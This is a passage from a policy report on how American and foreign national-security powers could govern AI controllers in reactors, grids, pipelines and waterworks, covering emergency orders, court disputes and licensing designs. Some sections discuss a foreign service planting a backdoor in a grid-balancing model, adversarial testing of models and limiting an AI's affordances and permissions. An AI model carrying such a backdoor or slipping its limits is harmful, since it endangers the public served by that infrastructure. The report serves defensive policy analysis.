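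Congress, as well as the White House, has pressed the NRC to move faster. In 2024 it passed a bipartisan law directing the agency to work more efficiently. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the committee that oversees the NRC, praised its fastest ever second renewal of a reactor licence, completed in nearly half the usual time and at nearly half the usual cost (Capito, in *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*). An agency can speed up its work without losing its independence, and firing a commissioner who defends that independence does not help it do so.

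### Security as a reason for haste

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the government is using national security to loosen nuclear safety rules for the benefit of AI companies. The companies want more electricity than the grid can supply, and a large nuclear plant often takes ten to twenty years to develop, so officials present speed as essential to winning an AI race. Once they count speed as a security benefit, they can justify exposing the public to more radiation, even though nobody has shown that powering AI benefits the public enough to make up for it. Guerra and Khlaaf add that AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms that would supply them, so the customers as well as the suppliers have an interest in quick approval.

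Guerra and Khlaaf's main example is radiation limits. Regulators have long assumed that any dose carries a risk proportional to its size, and have required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Executive Order 14300 calls these principles flawed and directs the NRC to reconsider them. They object that no tested alternative exists. The research mostly supports them on the link between dose and risk. A 2023 study in the *BMJ* of about 310,000 nuclear workers found that deaths from cancer rose with dose, including at low doses. How much to spend on reducing small doses is a separate question. Kathryn Huff, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office under President Biden, told NPR that some operators had applied the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle too strictly.

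Defenders of the administration reply that delay also carries security risks. Military bases would wait longer for a secure power supply, and China is investing heavily in both AI and advanced reactors. The Just Security article opposes the orders but concedes that there may be some truth in this. It argues that China builds quickly partly because it lacks independent regulators and courts that can review their decisions, and that public distrust and lawsuits could eventually slow American projects.

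The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia suggest that licensing is only part of the delay. Their owners applied in March 2008, and the NRC issued the licences in February 2012. The first reactor did not enter commercial operation until July 2023. An 18-month limit on the review would have saved about two and a half years out of fifteen. Some of the construction delay involved design changes that needed the NRC's approval, so the agency was responsible for somewhat more of the delay than the licensing dates imply.

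The argument about delay is much weaker for AI controllers than for new reactors. If the NRC takes two more years to license a new reactor, the country goes without its electricity, whereas an existing reactor can keep running on conventional controls while the NRC reviews an AI controller. The exception would be a new design that cannot operate economically without AI.

Critics can also appeal to national security. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told CNN that political influence over a nuclear regulator puts the whole country at risk. She cited the Fukushima disaster, which courts later blamed on collusion between the Japanese government and the plant's owner.

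### Inspectors with security clearances

Governments can keep secrets and still allow outside scrutiny. In Britain, the civilian ONR licenses the sites where the country makes its nuclear warheads, although it does not regulate the design of the weapons. Its security-cleared inspectors can enter the buildings and enforce safety law there. In 2018 a court fined the company that ran the sites £1 million after the ONR prosecuted it over an electrical accident that endangered a worker. The Safety Board in the United States has access to similar secrets but no power to bring such a prosecution.

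A regulator can also publish its conclusions and keep the sensitive details in a secret annex. If an intelligence agency found a backdoor in a model that runs pumping stations, the public version could name the model and set a deadline for operators to remove it. The annex would explain how the agency knew. Cleared engineers from the safety regulator could read the annex and check that the removal order made sense.

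The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock attacks on nuclear plants, and a 2005 law requires it to report the results to Congress every year in a classified and an unclassified version. The public can see from the unclassified version how many exercises exposed weak defences, but not how the attackers got in.

The evidence that these measures work comes from individual cases, because nobody has run a controlled comparison. The mock attacks provide some of the better evidence. At nearly half the plants tested in the 1990s, they revealed significant weaknesses that background checks and written security plans had not revealed. The operators then had to correct those weaknesses.

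The United States is weakening some of its outside checks. In November 2026 the NRC published a rule that limits the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the reviews required by statute and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). An AI controller would probably count as novel, but the rule excludes threat assessment and physical security. The committee would also lose its right to propose new regulations and receive an answer within 90 days. The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

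A rule from October will also shorten public hearings. It limits most contested licensing hearings to between six and 18 months and starts them before the NRC's staff have finished their technical review, as The Vanguard USA reported in *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Someone who objects to an AI controller might have to argue the case before seeing the staff's conclusions.

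Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will also stop leading the mock attacks by 2028. Each plant's operator will then run the attack on its own defences while the NRC watches.

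## National security powers that already exist

American officials can already order a utility to switch off an AI controller in some circumstances, but otherwise they would need a new law. Most of their existing powers require an attack, a war or a foreign supplier. Few apply to an American-made model that simply makes bad decisions.

| Power | What has to happen first | Who decides | What they can order | How long it lasts |
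|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, section 108 | Congress declares war or a national emergency | NRC | Suspend licences, take back nuclear material, run a plant | Until the war or emergency ends |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | The president identifies a "grid security emergency" in writing | Energy Secretary | Any measure needed to protect or restore the high-voltage grid | 15 days, renewable |
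| Emergency order on grid equipment, August 2026 | The Energy Secretary finds that equipment linked to a hostile country poses an undue risk | Energy Secretary | Block purchases; isolate, disconnect or remove installed equipment | As long as the president renews the emergency each year |
| Commerce Department's technology supply rules | Commerce finds that technology linked to a foreign adversary poses an undue risk | Commerce Secretary | Ban the sale, installation or use of the technology, or set conditions | As long as the president renews the emergency each year |
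| Defense Production Act | The president finds an order necessary for national defence | The president, or a department he chooses | Put government orders first; demand information from companies | Until withdrawn, but Congress must periodically renew most of the Act |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) directives | TSA decides that transport security needs immediate action | TSA | Security measures at pipelines, railways and airlines | 90 days, or longer if an oversight board agrees |

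### Reactors in peace and war

The NRC rule 10 CFR 50.13 exempts companies applying for a reactor licence from having to design the plant to withstand attack by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person" (CustomsMobile, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*). The rule dates from 1967, when an objector argued that reactors planned in Florida should be able to survive an attack from Cuba. The NRC repeated the exemption for new reactors in Part 53 (CustomsMobile, *Attacks and destructive acts*).

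Operators must still protect their computers against cyberattacks up to the design basis threat. In practice, this duty depends on how strong the attackers are rather than who employs them. A utility with an AI feedwater controller would have to keep out a hacker as skilled as the design basis threat assumes, but not everything a foreign intelligence service could attempt. If AI gives ordinary criminals skills that only governments used to have, the NRC can raise the design basis threat without changing the 1967 rule.

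Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC suspend any reactor licence, take back nuclear material or order a plant to operate if it considers this necessary for "the common defense and security", but only after Congress declares war or a national emergency. The NRC can send people into a plant to recover material or run the plant, and the government must pay for any damage this causes. The section gives the president no role, so an emergency he declares alone does not trigger these powers. Congress last declared war in 1942, twelve years before the section became law.

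The NRC, a civilian regulator, would not need section 108 to deal with a compromised AI controller. The most useful security power over AI in reactors is the NRC's authority to issue orders to its licensees that take effect immediately, even in peacetime. In February 2002, five months after the attacks of 11 September, it ordered the operators of all working power reactors to strengthen security and kept the details secret. A similar order could require every operator to disconnect a suspect model.

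### Emergencies on the grid

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, is the strongest emergency power over the grid. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service has planted a backdoor in a model that several utilities use to balance power on high-voltage lines, and that it is about to use it. The U.S. Code sets out what could happen next:

1. The president states in writing that a grid security emergency exists, and promptly explains this to Congress.
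2. The Energy Secretary consults grid companies and other agencies as far as time allows.
3. The Secretary orders the utilities to return to conventional controls, "with or without notice, hearing, or report".
4. Officials give key staff at the utilities temporary access to the secret evidence, where practicable.
5. The order expires within 15 days. To renew it, the president must find again that the emergency continues or that the measure is still necessary.

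The fourth step makes it easier to warn operators who have no security clearance. The law also protects a utility that breaks a reliability standard by obeying the order, unless it was grossly negligent. If the utility runs up large costs that it cannot otherwise recover, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must create a way to recover them.

But a grid security emergency requires a malicious electronic act, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack, or the imminent danger of one. If the same model caused even a large blackout by misreading a forecast, section 215A would not apply. The section also excludes the local lines that carry electricity to homes. The Secretary can give orders to owners, users and operators of the high-voltage grid, but the company that made the model usually would not be one of them. A supplier that ran the model on its own computers might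 be covered, because the definition of grid infrastructure includes "virtual" assets.

Emergency orders about electricity shortages are more common. In July 2026, the Energy Department ordered a grid operator, at the operator's request, to run certain power stations during hot weather (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Secures Grid Across 17 States Amid Period of Hot Weather*, 2026). The usual legal basis for these orders is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which does not require an attack. The section could help officials restore power after an AI failure, but it covers the generation and delivery of electricity, so it is poorly suited to regulating software.

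These temporary powers can last a long time. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* reports that the department kept emergency orders for one event in force from June 2017 to March 2019.

### Foreign equipment and software

On 26 August 2026 Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment on the high-voltage grid. The executive order is number 14421 in the Federal Register and 14420 on the White House's website. It relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad.

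The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) lets the Energy Secretary block the purchase or installation of equipment that meets two conditions. The equipment, or its software, maintenance or remote access, must come from someone under the control or jurisdiction of a hostile government. It must also pose an undue risk of sabotage, disruption or catastrophic damage, or another unacceptable risk to national security. Hostile governments include those under a US arms embargo, such as China's, and any others the Secretary adds.

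The order also covers equipment that utilities have already installed. The Secretary can tell them to isolate, disconnect or replace it, but must first consider whether this would endanger the power supply and whether safe replacements exist. Disconnecting an AI controller that balances the grid, for example, could cause the failure officials were trying to prevent. The department had until 24 December 2026 to publish any rules it needed.

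The order's list of equipment includes programmable logic controllers, larger control systems and the safety systems that shut down machinery. The order would clearly cover a Chinese-made controller with a built-in AI model. It is less certain to cover a Chinese open-weight model that a utility downloads and runs on American hardware, because the order restricts foreign-produced equipment and treats software as something that comes with that equipment.

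The law firm Pillsbury describes the order as an expanded revival of one from Trump's first term, which President Biden suspended on his first day in office in 2021. A utility deciding what to buy for the next thirty years cannot rely on an emergency order to remain in force after the president who signed it leaves office.

A 2019 executive order gives the Commerce Department a similar power over information and communications technology in every sector. Commerce can ban or set conditions on technology from companies linked to foreign adversaries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This power covers the use of a product as well as its sale, so it could probably apply to the downloaded Chinese model. In June 2024 Commerce used it to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans and, from the end of September, from sending updates to existing customers.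 Commerce can also write rules for a whole category of products. It did so in January 2025 for Chinese and Russian software in internet-connected cars, and could do the same for AI controllers in infrastructure.

A supplier might have a defence in court because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 forbids a president to restrict "informational materials". In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped the Commerce Department from banning TikTok. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download could argue that the model is also informational material, but the argument would be weaker for a controller sold inside a machine.

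Both powers depend on where a product comes from, which is a poor guide to whether it is safe. Under the same order, the Energy Secretary could remove a well-tested Chinese controller but would have no power over an untested American one.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Under the Act, the president can make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers'. Its definition of national defence includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. After an attack on AI controllers, the government could use the Act to get replacement equipment to utilities quickly.

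The Act also lets the government demand information from companies. In October 2023 Biden issued an order under it requiring developers of the largest AI models to report on their training and safety tests, but Trump cancelled that order in January 2025. A future president could ask developers which utilities use their models. That list would help officials find every site with the same flaw.

Neither use lets officials judge whether an AI controller is safe, and the Act could even undermine a supplier's safety limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic provide its Claude models to the military without certain restrictions, though he didn't carry out the threat. If the Act allows such an order, officials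 could try to make a supplier provide a model for a power station even if the supplier considered it too unreliable for the job. It is unsettled whether a law about priorities and supply can make a company change its product.

### Directives that stop at the government's door

By law, CISA's binding operational directives apply only to civilian federal agencies. CISA can order the Treasury to install a software update, but it can only advise a private water company to do so. The White House kept this distinction in Executive Order 14409.

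Federally owned infrastructure is a partial exception. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs seven reactors, is a government corporation, so CISA's directives probably apply at least to its ordinary computer systems.

CISA has some powers to obtain information from private companies. It can demand that internet providers identify the owner of a vulnerable industrial device so that it can warn the owner. A 2022 law also directs it to require infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Neither power lets it order an operator to disconnect an AI controller.

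### The Colonial Pipeline attack

Pipeline security is the clearest American example of a security agency turning voluntary advice into binding rules for private infrastructure. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) became responsible for it after the September 11 attacks and relied on voluntary guidelines for nearly twenty years. Congress's auditors found that TSA's pipeline security branch had just one full-time employee in 2014.

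On 7 May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide locked computers at Colonial Pipeline and demanded a ransom. Colonial's pipeline runs about 5,500 miles from Texas to New Jersey and carried roughly 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. The hackers had entered through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. They hit the business network, and the company found no evidence that they had reached the pipeline's controls. Colonial shut the pipeline down anyway in case the attack spread.

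Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran out. Colonial paid about $4.4 million and restarted the pipeline on 12 May. The Justice Department later recovered roughly half the money.

TSA issued its first directive on 27 May, less than three weeks after the attack. It required the most important pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a cybersecurity coordinator available at all times, and compare their defences with TSA's guidelines. TSA could act so quickly because it already had legal authority to issue urgent security directives without public comment. Such a directive can last longer than 90 days only if an oversight board ratifies it.

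A second directive, issued in July 2021, contained detailed instructions and deadlines, and TSA initially kept its text from the public. Operators objected that TSA had consulted them too little and had applied rules suited to office computers to pipeline equipment. An office can install a software update overnight, but a pipeline company may have to test it first and wait for a planned shutdown, because a faulty update could stop the flow of fuel. Some old controllers cannot support modern passwords. Many operators asked TSA to let them use other measures.

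In July 2022 TSA replaced most of the detailed instructions with required results. Operators must separate their networks so that the pipeline can keep running if the office network is compromised, control who has access, watch for intruders, and install updates in order of risk. Each operator writes its own plan for doing this, and TSA approves it. TSA also extended the deadline for reporting incidents to 24 hours.

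TSA has since renewed the directives repeatedly. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent regulation for pipelines and railways, and this time it invited public comment. Until a permanent rule takes effect, the requirements will expire unless TSA keeps renewing the directives.

An AI controller on a pipeline would have to fit into the operator's approved plan. If the model ran on a cloud service connected through the office network, the operator would need to show that fuel could still flow if that connection failed. TSA would have no similar reason to ask whether the model handles a pressure surge correctly, because its directives address intrusions.

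The pipeline case supports both sides of the argument over who should regulate. TSA, a security agency, issued rules in weeks, while sector regulators often take years. But its detailed rules suited the equipment poorly, and it took another year to produce a version that operators found workable. TSA also needed a law that already covered pipelines, and no equivalent law lets a security agency give urgent orders to waterworks.

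### Australia, Britain and China

Australia gives its government more power to intervene directly than the United States does. Its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers eleven sectors, including energy, water and transport. The home affairs minister can authorise officials to demand information or order a company to act if a serious incident threatens the country's stability, defence or security and existing regulators cannot deal with it effectively. These powers apply only if the company is unwilling or unable to respond properly itself, and an order to act must be proportionate and technically feasible.

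The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to the NSA, can take over a company's response to a cyberattack as a last resort. Its staff may enter the company's computer systems, change data and remove software. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree, and each authorisation lasts no more than 20 days.

In late 2024 Australia extended its powers to demand information and order action so that they also cover incidents other than cyberattacks. The government could therefore probably use them if an AI controller was about to cause a blackout by mistake. Section 215A of the American law would not cover that case. Australian companies must also maintain a risk management programme, and the regulator can order them to correct a serious weakness in it. Officials can therefore act before an emergency, though they don't approve each new AI system.

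In Britain, one civilian body, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), regulates both nuclear safety and nuclear security. Under regulations from 2003, the operator of a civil nuclear site must have a security plan that the ONR has approved. The plan covers computers as well as fences and guards, so an operator might have to change it before installing an AI controller. Ministers can direct the ONR on national security grounds.

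The ONR has shown that it will enforce these plans. In October 2024 a court fined Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's largest nuclear site, £332,500 after the ONR prosecuted it over cybersecurity failures. The company had left sensitive nuclear information poorly protected and had missed required annual checks on its office systems and operational technology. The ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses, but it could act without an attack or a declared emergency.

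China relies more on routine security control. Under regulations that took effect in September 2021, government departments decide which networks in sectors such as energy, transport and water count as critical information infrastructure. Operators of these networks must check the backgrounds of key staff, assess network security at least once a year and report major incidents. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, supervises the system.

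Chinese operators of critical infrastructure must also consider whether a new product could endanger national security and, if so, submit the purchase for official review. In May 2023 the internet regulator announced that products from the American chipmaker Micron had failed such a review and told these operators to stop buying them. A Chinese power company buying a foreign AI controller could face the same process. The review lets the state object before the system runs, which most American powers do not, but companies have little chance of challenging the decision in an independent court.

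### How far American courts will go

American courts rarely overrule a president's judgement that something threatens national security, but they are more willing to review whether officials followed the law. In 2012 President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company, Ralls, to give up four wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, though the court did not question Obama's view of the danger.

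The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested how far such powers reach against an American AI company. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, described the designation as the first made publicly against a US company under these procurement laws.

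The effects reached nuclear agencies immediately. On 28 February the NRC denied a request to authorise a Claude model for its own use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons, paused work that used Anthropic's AI. Reactor operators could still choose their own software, because the designations concern what the government and its contractors buy.

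Hegseth used two laws, and courts have ruled in opposite ways on them. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Anthropic's open insistence on contract terms did not fit that definition, even with the greatest deference to the Pentagon. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied it a fair process.

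Lin's ruling also examined the technical evidence. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Officials also failed to explain why milder measures would not work. The required risk assessment came from the official negotiating the contract instead of the intelligence official named in the regulations.

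The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold Hegseth's designation of Anthropic under this law. The majority ruled that Anthropic manipulated Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the ground that a supplier that openly enforces limits on the use of its product is not a supply-chain risk under this law, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

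The majority's reading could affect safety limits in infrastructure. For example, if a supplier built a controller for a reactor on an Army base, trained it to refuse rapid increases in power, and then refused the Army's request to remove that limit, the Pentagon could argue that the limit was a manipulation of the product. The case was about surveillance and weapons, so a court might treat a limit that protects a reactor differently. According to Newsmax, this law could also extend a ban to the wider civilian government after a review by several agencies.

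The dispute was still open in November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

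Court review is also slow. Nearly six months passed between the designation and Lin's final ruling, although she had temporarily blocked the designation in March. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, partly because the country was at war. A utility that received a mistaken order to disconnect an AI controller would probably have to obey the order before it could contest it. A 15-day grid order could expire before a judge heard the case.

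### An American model in an American waterworks

Existing powers are strong enough to handle most grid emergencies and most foreign equipment, but they give the government little control over a private operator that wants to install an American AI controller when there is no emergency. The NRC can require prior approval for some changes at reactors, and TSA approves the cybersecurity plans of major pipelines. Most other operators need no federal permission to install such a controller.

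Existing national security powers appear to leave a gap when a town uses an American AI model to set the chlorine dose in its drinking water. Section 215A covers the grid, and TSA's directives cover transport. Commerce would need a link to a foreign adversary before it could act. CISA could offer the town advice, and the Defense Production Act might help it obtain equipment such as a dosing pump.

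The Environmental Protection Agency can issue emergency orders when contamination of drinking water, or a threatened attack on the supply, poses an imminent and substantial danger to health and state and local authorities have not acted. If an AI model controlling a town's water treatment began adding too much of a chemical to the water, the agency could order the town to turn the model off, but it could not require the town to prove beforehand that the model was safe.

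## How a national security regime could be built

A government could give security bodies a say over AI controllers in three main ways. Under security licensing, a security body would approve each controller itself. Under joint licensing, the safety regulator would issue the licence, but a security body would set the standard for resisting attacks and could veto an application. Under an emergency-only regime, each sector's ordinary rules would apply until an attack or another crisis triggered special powers.

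| | Security licensing | Joint licensing | Emergency-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Fast in a crisis, but slow to start because the body must hire engineers for every sector | Slow if one review waits for the other | No extra wait before installation, but officials may act too late |
| **Expertise** | Strong on attackers, weak on plants | Strong on both, if the two bodies share what they know | Depends on the sector's regulator |
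| **Secrecy** | Secret evidence could decide ordinary applications | Secret evidence affects only the attack standard and vetoes | Little until an emergency |
| **Cost** | A new licensing staff, and two approvals wherever the safety regulator keeps its role | Two staffs but one application | Lowest, unless something goes wrong |
| **Accountability** | One body is responsible, but outsiders can check little of its work | The licence is public, but each body can blame the other | Clear in normal times, but operators can rarely contest an emergency order in time |

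The entries are judgements based on comparable arrangements, not measurements. One comparison for joint licensing is American telecommunications, where the Federal Communications Commission licenses foreign-owned carriers but consults the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments on national security and normally follows their advice. China Mobile's American subsidiary applied in 2011, the government recommended refusal in 2018, and the Commission refused in 2019. In 2020 President Trump gave the departments 120 days for a first review and another 90 for difficult cases. A veto over AI controllers would need a deadline too, or officials could block an application for years without giving a reason.

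Requiring a second approval catches more dangerous controllers but also rejects more safe ones. Suppose the safety regulator and the security body each miss 20% of dangerous controllers and wrongly reject 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Together they would miss 4% of the dangerous ones (0.2 × 0.2) but reject 19% of the safe ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). That tradeoff is worthwhile at a reactor, which can keep using conventional controls, but not for a leak detector that would save water. A second approval also helps less if the security body looks only for sabotage, because it would then catch few of the design mistakes that the safety regulator missed.

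Most American infrastructure outside nuclear power already has something close to an emergency-only regime. Officials may not learn about an AI controller until it fails, and many emergency powers apply only when there is an attack or a foreign supplier is involved.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill would put the Energy Department in charge of testing AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, the same threshold that Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King used in their 2024 framework. The tests would be classified and would include attacks by experts as skilled as real adversaries. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the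 numbers a model learns in training). A developer that released a model without taking part would be liable for a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The department would estimate how likely each model was to cause an "adverse AI incident", a term that includes threats to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release its model even if the results were terrible. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would recommend to Congress a permanent system, which might include licences. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

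The bill would do little about AI controllers. Like the 2024 framework, it would miss small models that adjust valves, and the Energy Secretary could change the threshold only with Congress's approval. The bill also defines "deploy" as giving people outside the developer access to a model. The tests would therefore apply to a developer that released a large language model but not to a utility that later connected the model to its pumps. The department would report its findings to the developer but would have no duty to tell the utility.

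The department's national laboratories have the skills for classified testing, but the department also promotes AI through its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research. It has signed agreements for it with Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*. The department could therefore end up testing its own partners' products, a milder version of the conflict of interest that led Congress to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission.

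The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

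Other proposals involve different departments or narrower tests. The ATOMIC Act, a House bill, would have the Energy Department check whether models reveal sensitive nuclear information or behave unpredictably in high-stakes settings. It would apply only to companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. Senate leaders discussed letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Rivalry within Congress could also delay a law. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI committee to protect their own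 jurisdictions, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Which systems to cover

What an AI does and where it is used is a better test than computing power. The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, calls this combination the deployment context. A model that transcribes old documents for the military is much less dangerous than one that helps it aim weapons. A context is "high-stakes" if a malfunction could have severe effects and the system is so complex, or leaves so little time to respond, that the failure could spread. Critical infrastructure is one of the Playbook's examples, but by the same reasoning a tool that only searches a nuclear plant's maintenance manuals would not be high-stakes.

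A regulator could combine the consequence of failure with the authority it gives the AI. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Worst effect of a failure | The AI only advises | It acts within limits that separate equipment enforces | It acts without such limits, or can change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Local:** fewer than 10,000 people lose a service and nobody is in danger | No special rules | The operator registers the system | The safety regulator must approve it |
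| **Regional:** up to 1 million people lose a service, or some could die | The operator registers the system | The safety regulator must approve it | The safety regulator must approve it after a security review |
| **National:** more than 1 million people lose a service, or radiation escapes the site | The safety regulator must approve it if the operator uses it to run closer to a safety limit | The safety regulator must approve it after a security review | Forbidden |

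The outright ban follows the Playbook's advice to reject a few uses regardless of their benefits or safeguards, although the Playbook's example is direct control of nuclear weapons. The "worst effect" should count every site that runs the same model. If 50 pumping stations that each serve 9,000 people buy the same controller, a shared fault could cut off 450,000 people, so the controller should be classed as regional.

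American grid rules already count shared control in a similar way. Computers at a power station face stricter cybersecurity rules if they could disrupt 1,500 megawatts (MW) of generation within 15 minutes. Some owners can avoid those rules by splitting a station's control network into smaller parts. This helps if the parts are truly separate, because an attacker then has to break into each one. For AI, a regulator would also have to check that the separate parts did not run copies of the same model.

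Covering too many facilities could make the regime unworkable. If each of the roughly 150,000 American water systems submitted one application, and each application took 40 hours to review, the work would occupy about 3,300 full-time staff for a year, probably more people than the NRC employs. About 400 of these systems serve more than 100,000 people each, and together they supply nearly half the population. Nine or ten reviewers could handle their applications in a year. The smaller systems would still need protection, but the regulator could require them to install a simple limiting device instead of reviewing every model.

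### Who applies, and with what evidence

The operator is the natural applicant for a licence because it decides what the AI can read and command. But a small waterworks may be unable to explain a model it bought, and 200 operators that buy the same model should not each have to prove the same facts about it. Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design once and then certify each aircraft. Similarly, the supplier of an AI controller could obtain one approval for the model, and each operator could then apply to install it. However, the supplier and operator could blame each other after an accident. Thapa and colleagues found that responsibility for a model's behaviour, its updates and the switch to a backup is often unclear, so a licence should name who is responsible for each.

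The evidence a regulator requires should match the authority the AI is given. For a controller inside fixed limits, the operator would show that the plant stays safe even if the model sends the worst instruction the limits allow, and that the limiting device and the conventional backup work. The operator could also run the controller for six months without carrying out its instructions, so that engineers can compare them with what the plant's staff did. If the regulator instead required proof that the model never fails, no operator could finish the testing.

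Operators can already test for some attacks. In April 2026 the Energy Department announced the Mjölnir AI Testbed, built with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* reports that utilities and suppliers upload a model, attack it and compare it with others, and that the testbed measures how likely the model is to behave unsafely, leak data or degrade after a failure. These results are useful for a security review, but they don't show what happens when the model controls a particular pump, so the safety regulator would still need to examine the installation.

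*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes turning such evidence into a certificate. An assessor would score each use of AI from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with its intended goals, effects on outsiders, human control and quality of records. For high-risk uses, every score would have to reach a minimum, so excellent records could not make up for an off switch that didn't work. The certificate would list any conditions and an expiry date, and the authority could revoke it after an incident. It would be machine-readable, so a grid operator could check immediately whether an AI controller was still approved.

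The scores themselves are less convincing. The nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States know of no method to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, so a precise risk score could be based on guesswork. Saparning's formula also approves systems with high risk scores, which makes sense only if a score of 100 means safe.

### Vetting suppliers and staff

A controller that passes every test can still be dangerous if someone untrustworthy can change it afterwards. American nuclear plants already check the background and psychological fitness of people who work unescorted in the most sensitive areas. The same NRC rule covers anyone who could affect safety or security electronically, even from another site. A supplier's engineer with remote access to a reactor's AI would probably already need vetting, but an engineer with the same access at a waterworks might not.

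A new regime could require full security clearances only for people who can alter the installed model or its limits, and require two of them to approve each change. Two approvals make it harder for a hacker with one stolen password to pass as a trusted employee. A broader rule could require clearances for all of a supplier's staff, but clearances can take many months, and the rule would exclude many small firms and foreign engineers. It would also be impossible to vet everyone who wrote the open-source code or labelled the training data.

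The security body could check who owns each supplier, where it runs its computers, and which outside models and data it uses. Thapa and colleagues recommend keeping a record of these details through every update, but they point out that knowing where a model came from does not prove that it behaves safely. The law should also define an unacceptable supplier narrowly, because officials can use a "supply-chain risk" label against a company that refuses their contract terms, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows.

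### Limits on permissions and connections

The Playbook calls an AI system's means of acting on the world, such as internet access or a cable to a valve, "affordances", and its authorisation to use them "permissions". An operator should provide only the affordances that the task needs, then restrict the permissions to the minimum. Removing an affordance is the stronger protection, because a system with no cable to a valve cannot close it even if a software fault breaks the rule against doing so.

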